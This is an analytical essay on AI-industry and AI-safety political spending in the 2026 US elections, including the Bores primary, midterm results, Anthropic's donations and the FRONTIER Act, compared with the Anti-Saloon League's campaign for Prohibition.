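Leading the Future's $8 million was four times what Neyman had thought an attack would cost. His 10% discount covered only attacks provoked by donations, so the higher total does not by itself show that the discount was too low. The super PAC cited the RAISE Act as its reason for opposing Bores and would probably have attacked him without those donations. It is unknown how much it increased its spending in response to his supporters. If every $1 million in early donations provoked $2 million in attacks, the discount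 should have been 50%, and a percentage point would have cost about $190,000 in 2025. If every $1 million provoked $4 million in attacks, the attacks would have cancelled out the donations.

All of this assumes that the attacks hurt Bores. If they helped him, as Neyman came to believe, provoking them was an advantage and there should have been no discount. The evidence that they helped is his rise in the markets and the favourable coverage, but neither shows what would have happened without the advertisements. The claim is more plausible for the first $2.5 million of spending, which made him famous, than for the $5.5 million that followed.

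The larger gap in Neyman's model was that it allowed for opponents whom donations to Bores might provoke, but not for supporters whom those opponents might provoke in turn. Larsen gave $3.3 million because of the attacks on Bores, and Transformer attributes much of the other support to the same backlash. That money reduced the number of votes an individual's donation could buy. This accounts for part of the rise in Neyman's price, though the loss of the bonus for early money accounts for at least as much. Neyman also left out Bloomberg, who had promised $5 million by April to support a rival of Bores and eventually gave twice that. Bloomberg may have been responding to the money behind Bores, but the rival was a former aide, which was reason enough to help.

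### Whether the attack on Bores deterred anyone

Neyman thought Leading the Future cared less about keeping Bores out of Congress than about making an example of him. Bores was the underdog and would probably lose anyway, so the super PAC could take the credit. In April, acquaintances in Washington told Neyman that advisers were warning members of Congress not to support AI safety, for fear of the same treatment. If Neyman was right about the super PAC's aim, it succeeded. Kovacevich told Politico that advocates who described the defeat as progress were making excuses, since "you only need to spin when you don't succeed."

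Others thought the threat had lost its force. The day before the vote, Piper argued that Fairshake had succeeded because hardly anyone cares about crypto, while more and more voters care about AI. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown that AI safety advocates could raise money too. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, said politicians no longer seemed afraid of Leading the Future.

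Carson and Calvin have an interest in saying this, but people on the other side made similar admissions. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that the super PAC might have done better to support Bores, given Lasher's position on data centres. A person familiar with the super PAC's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run such a negative campaign against anyone again. Leading the Future's election-night statement did not mention Bores, which is odd because the group had campaigned against him as a warning to others.

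A third reading is that AI money hardly mattered. Lasher was the favourite before either network spent anything, and he had the outgoing congressman, the governor and Bloomberg behind him. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Voters also had other priorities. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, concluded that AI is not yet a winning issue but that opposing the industry may not be catastrophic. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Axios also doubted that candidates would now avoid the subject.

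The third reading is the most convincing explanation of who won the seat. It doesn't settle whether the attack deterred other politicians, because a threat can fail in Manhattan and still worry a legislator in Ohio. The attack probably frightened politicians less than Leading the Future had hoped, because Bores came closer to winning than almost anyone had expected and the man who beat him also wants to regulate AI.

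But a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a strict AI bill also has to consider whether anyone would help if they were attacked for it. Jobs and Democracy spent over $13 million on Bores. That was about a quarter of the nearly $50 million that Carson said his group, Public First, had raised by early 2026, and part of that total came from Anthropic and could not be spent on campaigns. At that price, Public First could have defended three or four candidates at most. A less famous legislator, in a district that reporters from New York don't cover, might have to face $8 million of attacks with much less help.

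## AI political spending in the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House. Public First and Leading the Future, the networks that had fought over Alex Bores in New York, both claimed success. There is little evidence that their money decided more than a few races, and by the autumn both had largely withdrawn from contested races.

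### The results of 3 November

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to a Bloomberg tally that NDTV Profit republished shortly after the vote. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Two races, including a close Senate contest in Mississippi, were still undecided at the time, so its final number of winners may be as high as 43.

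Independent totals are lower than the two networks' own figures, which add up to at least $117 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that put the spending of all AI super PACs at $79 million. The tracker covers only House and Senate races, so it would leave out, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. It also probably misses much of what the networks spent through non-profits. On any count, the networks spent less than the crypto super PAC Fairshake ($166 million) and far less than Elon Musk (more than $445 million).

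Both networks had done better in the primaries. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, counted 25 primary wins and one loss for Leading the Future's candidates, with two primaries still to come. Public First's candidates had won ten of 11 races, and only Bores had lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First's record then worsened, partly because several Republicans it supported lost in November.

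### Why win rates do not measure influence

A network can raise its win rate by choosing candidates who would win anyway. Suppose that Leading the Future had backed 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97% chance, and eight in close races, each with a 45% chance. Even if its money had no effect at all, it could expect

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.45 = 42.4 winners.

It got 41. The inputs are invented, but the network did put most of its general election money into safe seats.

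The Texas Tribune (2026) found that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, had helped three candidates win nominations in crowded Texas primaries. For one of them, Gober, it paid for nearly half of all the advertising. Where one party nearly always wins the seat, spending in a contested primary may determine who holds it for years.

A count of wins also leaves out how much each race cost. Molly White, who runs the tracker that Stan cites, found in *Election results* that crypto and AI committees together got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but that only 72% of their primary spending went to the winning side. Public First also spent heavily on races it lost. Bores's race alone took between a fifth and a quarter of all the money the network says it spent.

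Winning candidates do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent its Florida money on Byron Donalds, who won and then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

A fair test would compare the results with what would have happened without the money. Researchers could record forecasts before a network starts spending, then check whether the candidates it funds beat their forecasts by more than similar candidates it doesn't fund. A network could learn more by choosing one candidate in each of 20 similar primaries, funding ten of them at random and comparing the vote shares of the two groups. Researchers would then have to compare the winners' votes in Congress on AI bills with those of unfunded members from the same party and similar districts. They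 would also need to know what the winners thought about AI before they were funded, because networks choose candidates who already agree with them. Networks have little reason to publish such a study, because it might show donors that they had wasted their money.

### Wiener, Rutinel and Foushee

Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, who won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. Rutinel won Colorado's closely divided 8th district after making his work on AI laws central to his campaign. In May 2026, however, the governor had replaced Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination with one that, according to the privacy group EPIC, removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

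Wiener and Rutinel will start in the majority, whereas Carrick Flynn would have started in the minority. Both have negotiated the wording of AI bills with companies and governors, which few members of Congress have done. But new members rarely pass major bills, and the majority is so large that one vote will seldom matter. It is also doubtful that the money helped much. Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state senate for almost ten years, and Rutinel ran in a year when Democrats won much harder seats than his.

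Public First is more likely to have decided the March primary of Valerie Foushee, a Democratic representative from North Carolina. It spent $1.6 million on her, and she led by only a little more than 1,000 votes in the first count, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The money would have changed the result if it won her one additional vote for every $1,600. This is quite plausible, since Eric Neyman estimated a much lower cost for Bores, at $300 and later $700 per vote.

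Foushee's rival, Nida Allam, was a progressive who might have voted for the same AI laws or stricter ones. Public First could therefore have decided the election without changing any votes in Congress. The main benefit may be that Foushee co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI.

### South Carolina and the retreat from contested races

Leading the Future's biggest effort in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, which President Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Graham got 46.5% of the vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that most of the effort came in the final weeks,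 when the seat already looked endangered. Graham's loss is therefore poor evidence that AI money hurts a candidate, but it shows that late support can fail to save one even in a very Republican state.

The networks avoided most other contests like this one. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Sledge and the campaign finance observers he interviewed concluded that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future said instead that money does more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their views on AI policy.

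Leading the Future's donors were also having doubts. Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed out of a planned $25 million donation after many of the company's employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, announced in October that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AI money in politics a failure. But the super PAC could have afforded to enter the close races it stayed out of, since it finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

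Public First also pulled back, even though voters agreed with it about regulation. Its co-founder Brad Carson had planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, compared with the 17 candidates in Bloomberg's tally. The AI industry's unpopularity can't fully explain this, although Public First may have worried that voters would dislike AI money from any source. The simplest explanation for both networks is that primaries are cheaper and have fewer voters to persuade.

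### What voters thought about AI

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

These results seem to contradict polls from earlier in the year, in which AI ranked near the bottom of voters' concerns. Just before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) still described voters as wary of AI but unlikely to choose a candidate because of it. Part of the difference comes from the question, since someone can call data centres a major factor without ranking them above prices or health care. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of extinction would have given the same answer.

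AI safety advocates can reasonably conclude that few legislators will lose votes by regulating AI companies, but not that voters want a law against catastrophic risks in particular. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue much more than they fear pro-AI spending. If he is right, public opinion has weakened Leading the Future's threats more than Public First could have by matching its budget.

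### The Democratic wave and party alignment

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This Democratic wave explains many of the results better than AI does. In the closest races, most Republicans lost, whether Public First or Leading the Future had backed them. If voters had been choosing mainly by candidates' positions on AI, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. The two groups of candidates are too small and too different for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that voters were punishing the Republican Party.

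Some Democrats campaigned hard against the AI industry. Miller and colleagues credit unease about data centres with helping Gina Hinojosa win the Texas governorship and Sherrod Brown return to the Senate from Ohio. But Democrats who said little about AI also won, and nobody has separated the effect of AI as an issue from that of the national swing.

Some evidence suggests that AI safety is becoming a Democratic cause. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm helped found Leading the Future, gave $116 million during the election, mainly to Republicans. Incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies. Trump's White House has even opposed an AI safety bill by a Republican state representative in Utah, Doug Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill, which was much like California's SB 53 and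 had the same thresholds and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, but died in the Utah Senate after the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and beat him by 69.5% to 30.5%. AI may have had little to do with his win, but the White House's opposition evidently did not destroy his support among Republican voters. In Congress, more than two dozen members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and one of its three chairs is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

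AI safety is not yet one party's issue, though hostility to AI companies increasingly comes from Democrats. The election could still lead voters to see AI safety as partisan, even if no Republican changes position. Several Republicans whom Public First backed will not be in Congress, and most of the votes for any AI safety bill will now come from Democrats.

### Anthropic's interest as a donor

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the network's non-profit, $40 million that the group could not use to influence elections. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million the group had raised, but that share is probably too high. Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that the group had passed $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which brought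 its total to $40 million out of at least $100 million, or at most 40%.

That is still a lot of money from one company with a commercial interest in AI law, and people at Anthropic can also give separately. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. In April the company set up a political action committee that can donate directly to candidates. Employees fund it voluntarily, giving up to $5,000 each a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

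The restriction on Anthropic's gifts also allows advertising that helps politicians. Public First Action ran an advertisement telling viewers that New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and urging them to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer points out that tax law doesn't necessarily treat the advertisement as political activity, because it did not tell anyone how to vote. It isn't known whether Anthropic's money paid for it.

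In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies get regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's. A safety law could do this by costing rivals more. Suppose a law requires tests that cost $20 million a year. A company that already spends $15 million on such tests would have to spend only $5 million more, while a rival that does none would have to spend the full $20 million. Both would be worse off, but the first company would gain an advantage over its rival, and a small start-up might have to close.

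Anthropic's defenders reply that laws it supports, such as SB 53, exempt start-ups from their main requirements. Anthropic has also asked for rules that could hurt its own business. When it announced its second gift, it argued that governments should be able to fine developers and ultimately slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A company that cared only about its profits would be unlikely to want governments to have this power, especially after the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June.

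Other parts of the same announcement fit Sacks's accusation better. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against "distillation", where a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. These may be good policies, but they would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic may sincerely fear AI and also profit from the laws it favours, so arguing about its motives will not settle much. A more useful test of Public First's independence would be whether it supports a good bill that Anthropic opposes.

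Leading the Future's donors have at least as much money at stake as Public First's. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network has also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group believes breaks federal disclosure rules. This weakens any claim that Public First's side is uniquely compromised. But Public First has presented itself as the public's defence against the industry, so it can expect closer scrutiny of its links to an AI company.

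### Leicht's argument against concentrated money

In the summer of 2026, Anton Leicht, the commentator who had opposed building a popular movement, wrote about the problem of political money in *The Flood*. He expected many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies went public, and many of them to spend money on AI safety. He feared that only a few organisations, all similar to one another, would be ready to receive it.

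His main example was the Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would trade outside audits for a three-year freeze on state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release on 4 June, and that unions and consumer groups also opposed it. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one AI safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

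Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, went further and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht complains that the advertisements, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children, left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings.

Leicht liked the draft, but he admits that it would almost certainly have failed even without the advertisements. He worries that the next legislator willing to make an unpopular trade for AI safety may see what happened to Trahan and propose nothing. He accepts that the groups had reasons for their choice. They expected to get a better deal by waiting, and they needed to keep the support of the child safety groups, unions and populists who had helped defeat the ban on state AI laws in 2025. But because so few groups can spend large sums, the ones that do set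 the strategy for everyone else.

He also thinks that concentrated money provokes opposition. When a few similar organisations supply most of the money, opponents can easily identify them, attack them and raise money against them, often for a fraction of the original cost. If one network endorses a candidate, the other has an incentive to attack, to keep its rival's ally out of Congress and to avoid looking weak. Other politicians notice that AI money makes the whole race about AI, so they avoid the subject. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have encouraged their members to do so.

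He recommends funding many independent groups that disagree with one another. A Republican who cares about national security could then hear about AI safety from other Republicans, and a critic of big technology companies from people with no ties to those companies. He also recommends that future donors announce what they would fund before they have the money, so that experienced political staff have time to build the groups.

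Leading the Future's record is good evidence for Leicht's view of backlash. Its attack on Bores motivated AI safety donors and helped cost it Brockman's second $25 million. The industry's spending also led to the launch in June of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC meant to counter it. Guardrails spent more than $1 million opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom American Mission was supporting, and both lost. But Guardrails is not the kind of diversity Leicht had in mind. It gave donors another way to attack the industry, which shows that having more organisations can make the conflict fiercer.

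Leicht's plan also has a weakness he doesn't resolve. The new organisations would still depend on the same sources of money. If most of the donors work at AI companies, reporters will trace the funding back to those companies, and the donors may profit from the laws their groups support. Leicht hopes that open disagreement among the groups will make them look less like one influence campaign. It probably would, provided they were free to oppose their donors' employers.

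### The case for concentration

Advocates of a single strategy, whose argument Leicht takes seriously, expect Democrats to write any important AI law. They argue that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion, so AI safety advocates should join that coalition and fund it. They also say a large fund can protect allies from attacks like the $8 million one on Bores, which a dozen small groups can't credibly promise to do.

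Leicht replies that additional money soon stops helping. If the number of votes a campaign wins grew with the square root of its spending, for example, spending $16 million in one race would win four times as many votes as spending $1 million. Splitting the same $16 million evenly across 16 races would win 16 times as many votes as spending $1 million in one race, which is four times as many as spending it all in one race.

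This is a good argument for spreading money meant to win votes, but it doesn't answer the point about protection. A frightened legislator cares how much help is available in one race at short notice. AI safety donors could meet both needs by keeping one large fund to defend legislators under attack and funding separate groups to find new allies. The large fund would have to stop attacking legislators for compromises that other advocates support, or it would frighten away the people it was meant to protect.

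### The bill and the networks after the election

Trahan continued despite the advertisements. On 23 July she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It had five original cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan changed the bill on 19 November, after the Democrats' victory. Her new outline would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

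| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's changes, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws** | Suspended for three years if they regulate AI development | No new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Only weaker state laws give way |
| **Federal duties** | Safety plans, audits twice a year, incident reports | Safety plans, audits and incident reports, depending on the developer's size | Broader incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors |
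| **Obernolte's position** | Co-author | Sponsor | Has not agreed |

The groups that rejected the June draft can claim that waiting worked, since Trahan now offers federal audits without asking states to give up stronger laws. The election probably did more than the advertisements to bring this about. The new terms are better only if they can pass. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who would help win over other Republicans. If she does, the bill may be stronger but less likely to become law, the kind of outcome that worries Leicht.

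Obernolte would rather move quickly. In late November he still hoped the House would approve the summer version before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia and the heads of a technology trade group and a privacy group disagreed about preemption at a conference in Washington on 1 December, but that none of them predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

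Carson expects AI to be a test for presidential candidates of both parties in 2028. Leading the Future plans to spend in that campaign too, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates that group backs. Leading the Future has the easier task in Congress, because 41 senators can block a bill that needs 60 votes. Its support for safe incumbents may matter more than it appears to if it makes those members willing to listen when a bill comes up. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next legislative session, and the White House may oppose it again.

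## The Anti-Saloon League and Prohibition

Howard Hyde Russell, a lawyer turned minister, founded the Anti-Saloon League in Ohio in 1893 to end the trade in alcohol. In January 1919 the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned that trade nationwide. They repealed it in December 1933, the only time Americans have repealed a constitutional amendment. The League is a useful precedent for AI safety advocates because it pursued a single cause through both parties and because we know how its campaign ended.

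### One demand and many churches

Earlier opponents of alcohol had taken on too many causes. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, an extract from a history by Daniel Okrent, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union campaigned on about twenty other issues, including vegetarianism, and the Prohibition Party had a policy on post offices. In public the League talked only about alcohol. It ran no candidates of its own and supported any politician who voted "dry" (against alcohol), whatever his party. Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League* notes that it supported even politicians who drank.

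Protestant churches gave the League its voters and much of its money. In the 1890s its leaders had to raise the money for their own salaries. But the number of churches working with the League more than doubled between 1905 and 1915, according to Westerville Public Library's *Growing Influence*, and Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011) puts the number of contributing churches in the tens of thousands. The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller also gave money. The League hired lawyers, statisticians and publicists, and the historian K. Austin Kerr compares it to the large corporations of its day in *Organized for Prohibition* (1985).

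By 1916 the Anti-Saloon League had 50,000 lecturers, fundraisers and vote counters, and it spent more than $50 million in 2010 dollars on politics in a single year. Each of the AI networks spent a comparable amount on the 2026 midterms, but both had far fewer workers.

### How a few percent of voters decide an election

Wayne Wheeler joined the League in its first year and became its general counsel and chief lobbyist. He told the journalist Lincoln Steffens, "I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities." In a close race, a small group that cares only about alcohol can decide the winner if everyone else votes on other issues. Political scientists call this balance-of-power voting.

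Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, and a "wet" incumbent, who opposes banning alcohol, would normally beat a "dry" challenger by 52,000 to 48,000. If 3,000 of the incumbent's usual supporters follow the League and switch, he loses by 51,000 to 49,000. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so a bloc of 3% can overturn a lead of almost six points. In a referendum on alcohol, the same people would cast only 3% of the votes.

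The threat also changes what candidates promise. Suppose 5% of voters will support whichever candidate is dry, 1% will support whichever is wet, and the rest split evenly. The dry candidate then wins by 52% to 48%, so an ambitious politician will declare himself dry even if most of his constituents drink. But if the single-issue wets grow from 1% to 8%, the dry candidate loses by 51.5% to 48.5%, so the League can lose its power even if it keeps all its supporters.

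The League first used the method on a large scale in Ohio, where it opposed 70 sitting legislators of both parties, nearly half the legislature. All of them lost, and there were too many for all of them to have lost without its opposition.

In 1905 the League took on the Republican governor, Myron Herrick. He had signed a law letting communities vote to ban saloons, but only after persuading legislators to amend it. The League failed to find a Republican to run against him, so it supported the Democrat, John Pattison, and held more than 300 rallies against Herrick. The brewers' association sent its members a private letter asking them to help the governor. Wheeler got hold of it and sent thousands of copies to churches on the Sunday before the vote. Herrick lost, while every other Republican on the statewide ticket won. This is good evidence that voters objected to him in particular, but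 it doesn't show that alcohol was the only reason.

The League punished Herrick for compromising on a bill it wanted. In 2026, an AI safety group advertised against Lori Trahan for a similar compromise.

The League's opponents could also organise. Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage* quotes the brewers' political chief in Ohio, who told a secret meeting in 1908 that their candidate for governor had won and that the League had collapsed as a force in the state. He was badly wrong about the League's future, and the brewers and distillers did not stay united, partly because many brewers expected any ban to exempt beer.

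### The Eighteenth Amendment and the war

The League first sought local and state bans, then announced its campaign for a constitutional amendment in 1913. The new income tax was a major reason for the timing, because it could replace liquor duties, which had supplied as much as 40% of the federal government's revenue. The League had worked with western populists to get the income tax ratified. In December 1914 the House voted for an amendment by 197 to 190, well short of the two-thirds it needed.

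Historians disagree about whether the League could have won without the First World War. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* credits the League and its allies with electing two-thirds majorities in both houses of Congress in November 1916, five months before the United States entered the war. But *Humanities* considers it unlikely that Prohibition would have come about in peacetime. The League told Americans that brewing wasted grain and that the big brewers were German, so opposing Prohibition began to look disloyal.

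The dates suggest that both accounts are partly right. The League had its majorities in Congress before the war, but only 23 states had any kind of dry law, and ratification required 36. Congress sent the amendment to the states in December 1917, and they ratified it in just 394 days. Without the war, the League would probably have needed much longer to win the last dozen states.

The brewers' secrecy also hurt them. In September 1918 a Senate inquiry began hearings on the National German-American Alliance, a civic group that had campaigned against Prohibition. The hearings revealed that brewers had financed the group and secretly paid for newspapers in several cities. Wheeler had arranged the inquiry and kept his part in it quiet. The hidden funding was legal and useful to the brewers until someone exposed it at a very bad time for them. Undisclosed money in AI politics carries the same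 risk.

### The Volstead Act

The amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors" but did not define them. The Volstead Act of October 1919, which Wheeler helped to draft, defined them as anything containing more than 0.5% alcohol. Many people who had supported the amendment because they wanted to close saloons and stop the sale of spirits now found that the ban covered weak beer. Humanities describes supporters who wondered "what they had signed up for".

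The act was much looser about other things. People could keep whatever liquor they already owned, and the Yale Club in New York bought enough to last through Prohibition. Doctors could prescribe whiskey, farmers could let their fruit juice ferment, and one Californian firm sold 14 kinds of communion wine. A factory worker who wanted a beer after his shift had no such exemption. City politicians could therefore present the law as one that rich people had written for poor people, and the League's leaders made this easier by insulting Catholics and immigrants. *Pressure Politics*, an account the political scientist Peter Odegard wrote during Prohibition, documents this religious intolerance.

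Enforcement was weak from the start. The Prohibition Bureau had too little money, and its agents took bribes. New York's police commissioner once estimated that his city had 32,000 illegal bars. In *The War on Alcohol* (2016), the historian Lisa McGirr shows that agents and police were still harsh with immigrants, black Americans and the poor, and that Ku Klux Klan members volunteered to help them. So the law was ineffective and unfair, and the people who suffered most from it could vote.

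Wheeler blamed lenient judges, demanding prosecutors and corrupt agents, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Officials Lax, Drys Claim*. But he controlled many of the bureau's appointments, so he bore some of the responsibility. His rival Ernest Cherrington, who ran the League's publishing company, thought the League should now persuade people to stop drinking by choice. Wheeler outmanoeuvred him in 1924 and installed his own candidate as the League's head, according to Westerville Public Library's *Post-Ratification*. Three years later, after Wheeler's death, the League's convention voted to replace private pressure on officials with publicity and education (The Harvard Crimson, *Bacchus Deployed*, 1927), but by then the League's opponents were well organised.

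### Whether people drank less

Prohibition reduced drinking, at least at first. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so economists estimate them from deaths, arrests and hospital admissions. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* uses such figures to estimate that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70% of that level within several years.

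Other estimates range more widely. VoxEU's *Legalise it* reports that consumption per person was 63% lower in 1934 than in 1910 and did not recover until 1973. This probably overstates the law's effect, because consumption peaked in 1910, and in 1934 the country was in the Depression and bootleggers were still selling liquor that the statistics missed. By contrast, the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites an estimate that purchases fell by only 20% between the prewar years and the late 1920s. Miron himself later became more doubtful, concluding in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999) that the law had a modest effect and might even have increased drinking.

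The best evidence suggests that Prohibition had a real health benefit. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared death rates from liver disease across states and found that the national ban reduced cirrhosis by 10% to 20%, though state bans had done little. This benefit did not save the law, because voters could see the illegal bars and the gangsters but not the people who had stayed healthy. A law that prevents an AI catastrophe would have the same difficulty, since nobody would see the catastrophe.

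### Why repeal came in 1933

The wets eventually copied the League's lobbying and publicity methods. William Stayton, a former naval officer whom Time called the wet equivalent of Wheeler, built up the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment. Pierre du Pont and other industrialists financed it, partly because they hoped alcohol taxes would replace income taxes. Pauline Sabin, a Republican who had once supported Prohibition, founded a women's organisation for repeal in 1929, and after that the League could no longer claim to speak for wives and mothers.

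The League also gave up its independence from the parties. In 1928 it endorsed Herbert Hoover over Al Smith, a wet Catholic Democrat, and Time reported that the League had never before openly chosen between presidential candidates. It had little choice, since only Hoover was dry. But most of its followers were already Republicans, so it could shift few votes, and a bloc that always supports the same party can't threaten that party. Hoover won easily. When voters turned against the Republicans in the Depression, the League lost power along with them.

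Donors left as well. In June 1932 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who never drank and whose family had given the League large sums, publicly called for repeal. He wrote that drinking had generally increased and respect for the law had declined. Because of who he was, his statement did the League more harm than the loss of his money.

Historians differ over which of these causes mattered most. Jack Blocker, in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006), argues that repeal became possible mainly because of the Depression. The government was short of revenue, and Franklin Roosevelt said in his 1932 campaign that taxing beer alone would raise hundreds of millions of dollars. McGirr gives more weight to the anger of immigrant workers, who had begun moving to the Democrats in 1928. *Humanities* blames the League's methods, because a group that wins by intimidating people leaves many of them waiting to reverse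 the result.

The Depression best explains the timing of repeal, as Blocker argues. Bribery, raids and illegal bars were familiar by 1928, and the country still elected a dry president by a landslide. But the Depression does not explain why Americans abolished Prohibition instead of relaxing it. In March 1933 Congress legalised beer of 3.2% alcohol, which would have brought in revenue and satisfied many moderates, but the states still repealed the amendment. Nobody can know, but the League might have kept the ban on spirits for much longer if it had accepted weak beer in 1919.

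The ratification procedure also helped repeal. Congress sent the repeal amendment to specially elected state conventions, bypassing the legislatures, where the League still had allies. Voters chose delegates according to whether they favoured repeal, so the election was in effect a referendum, and the League's supporters had no more influence than other voters. Ratification took 288 days, over three months less than the Eighteenth Amendment had taken.

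Many AI safety advocates want a law more durable than an executive order. The League won a constitutional amendment, the most durable kind of law in the United States, but the amendment was repealed less than 15 years after it was ratified.

### Gamson's 53 groups

AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* cautions against learning too much from one movement. The sociologist William Gamson attempted a broader comparison in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He used histories of American movements to list several hundred groups active between 1800 and 1945 that had challenged someone in power and tried to mobilise people who were not yet organised. He then took a random sample and found enough information on 53 of the groups in it.

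Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative of its supporters. It won new advantages if those supporters got some of what the group had demanded.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 20 groups | 5 groups |
| **Not accepted** | 6 groups | 22 groups |

Gamson found that single-issue groups did better than groups with several issues, and that centralised groups that avoided internal splits also did better. The League's rise fits this pattern, and so does its decline, given its quarrel over enforcement. But Gamson also found that groups trying to remove or destroy their opponents almost always failed. The League is a striking exception, since it wanted to abolish an entire industry. Kerr describes Prohibition as aimed at the businesses that made and sold alcohol, taking away their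 right to trade. In 1920 the League would have scored well on both of Gamson's measures, neither of which accounts for how long a gain lasts.

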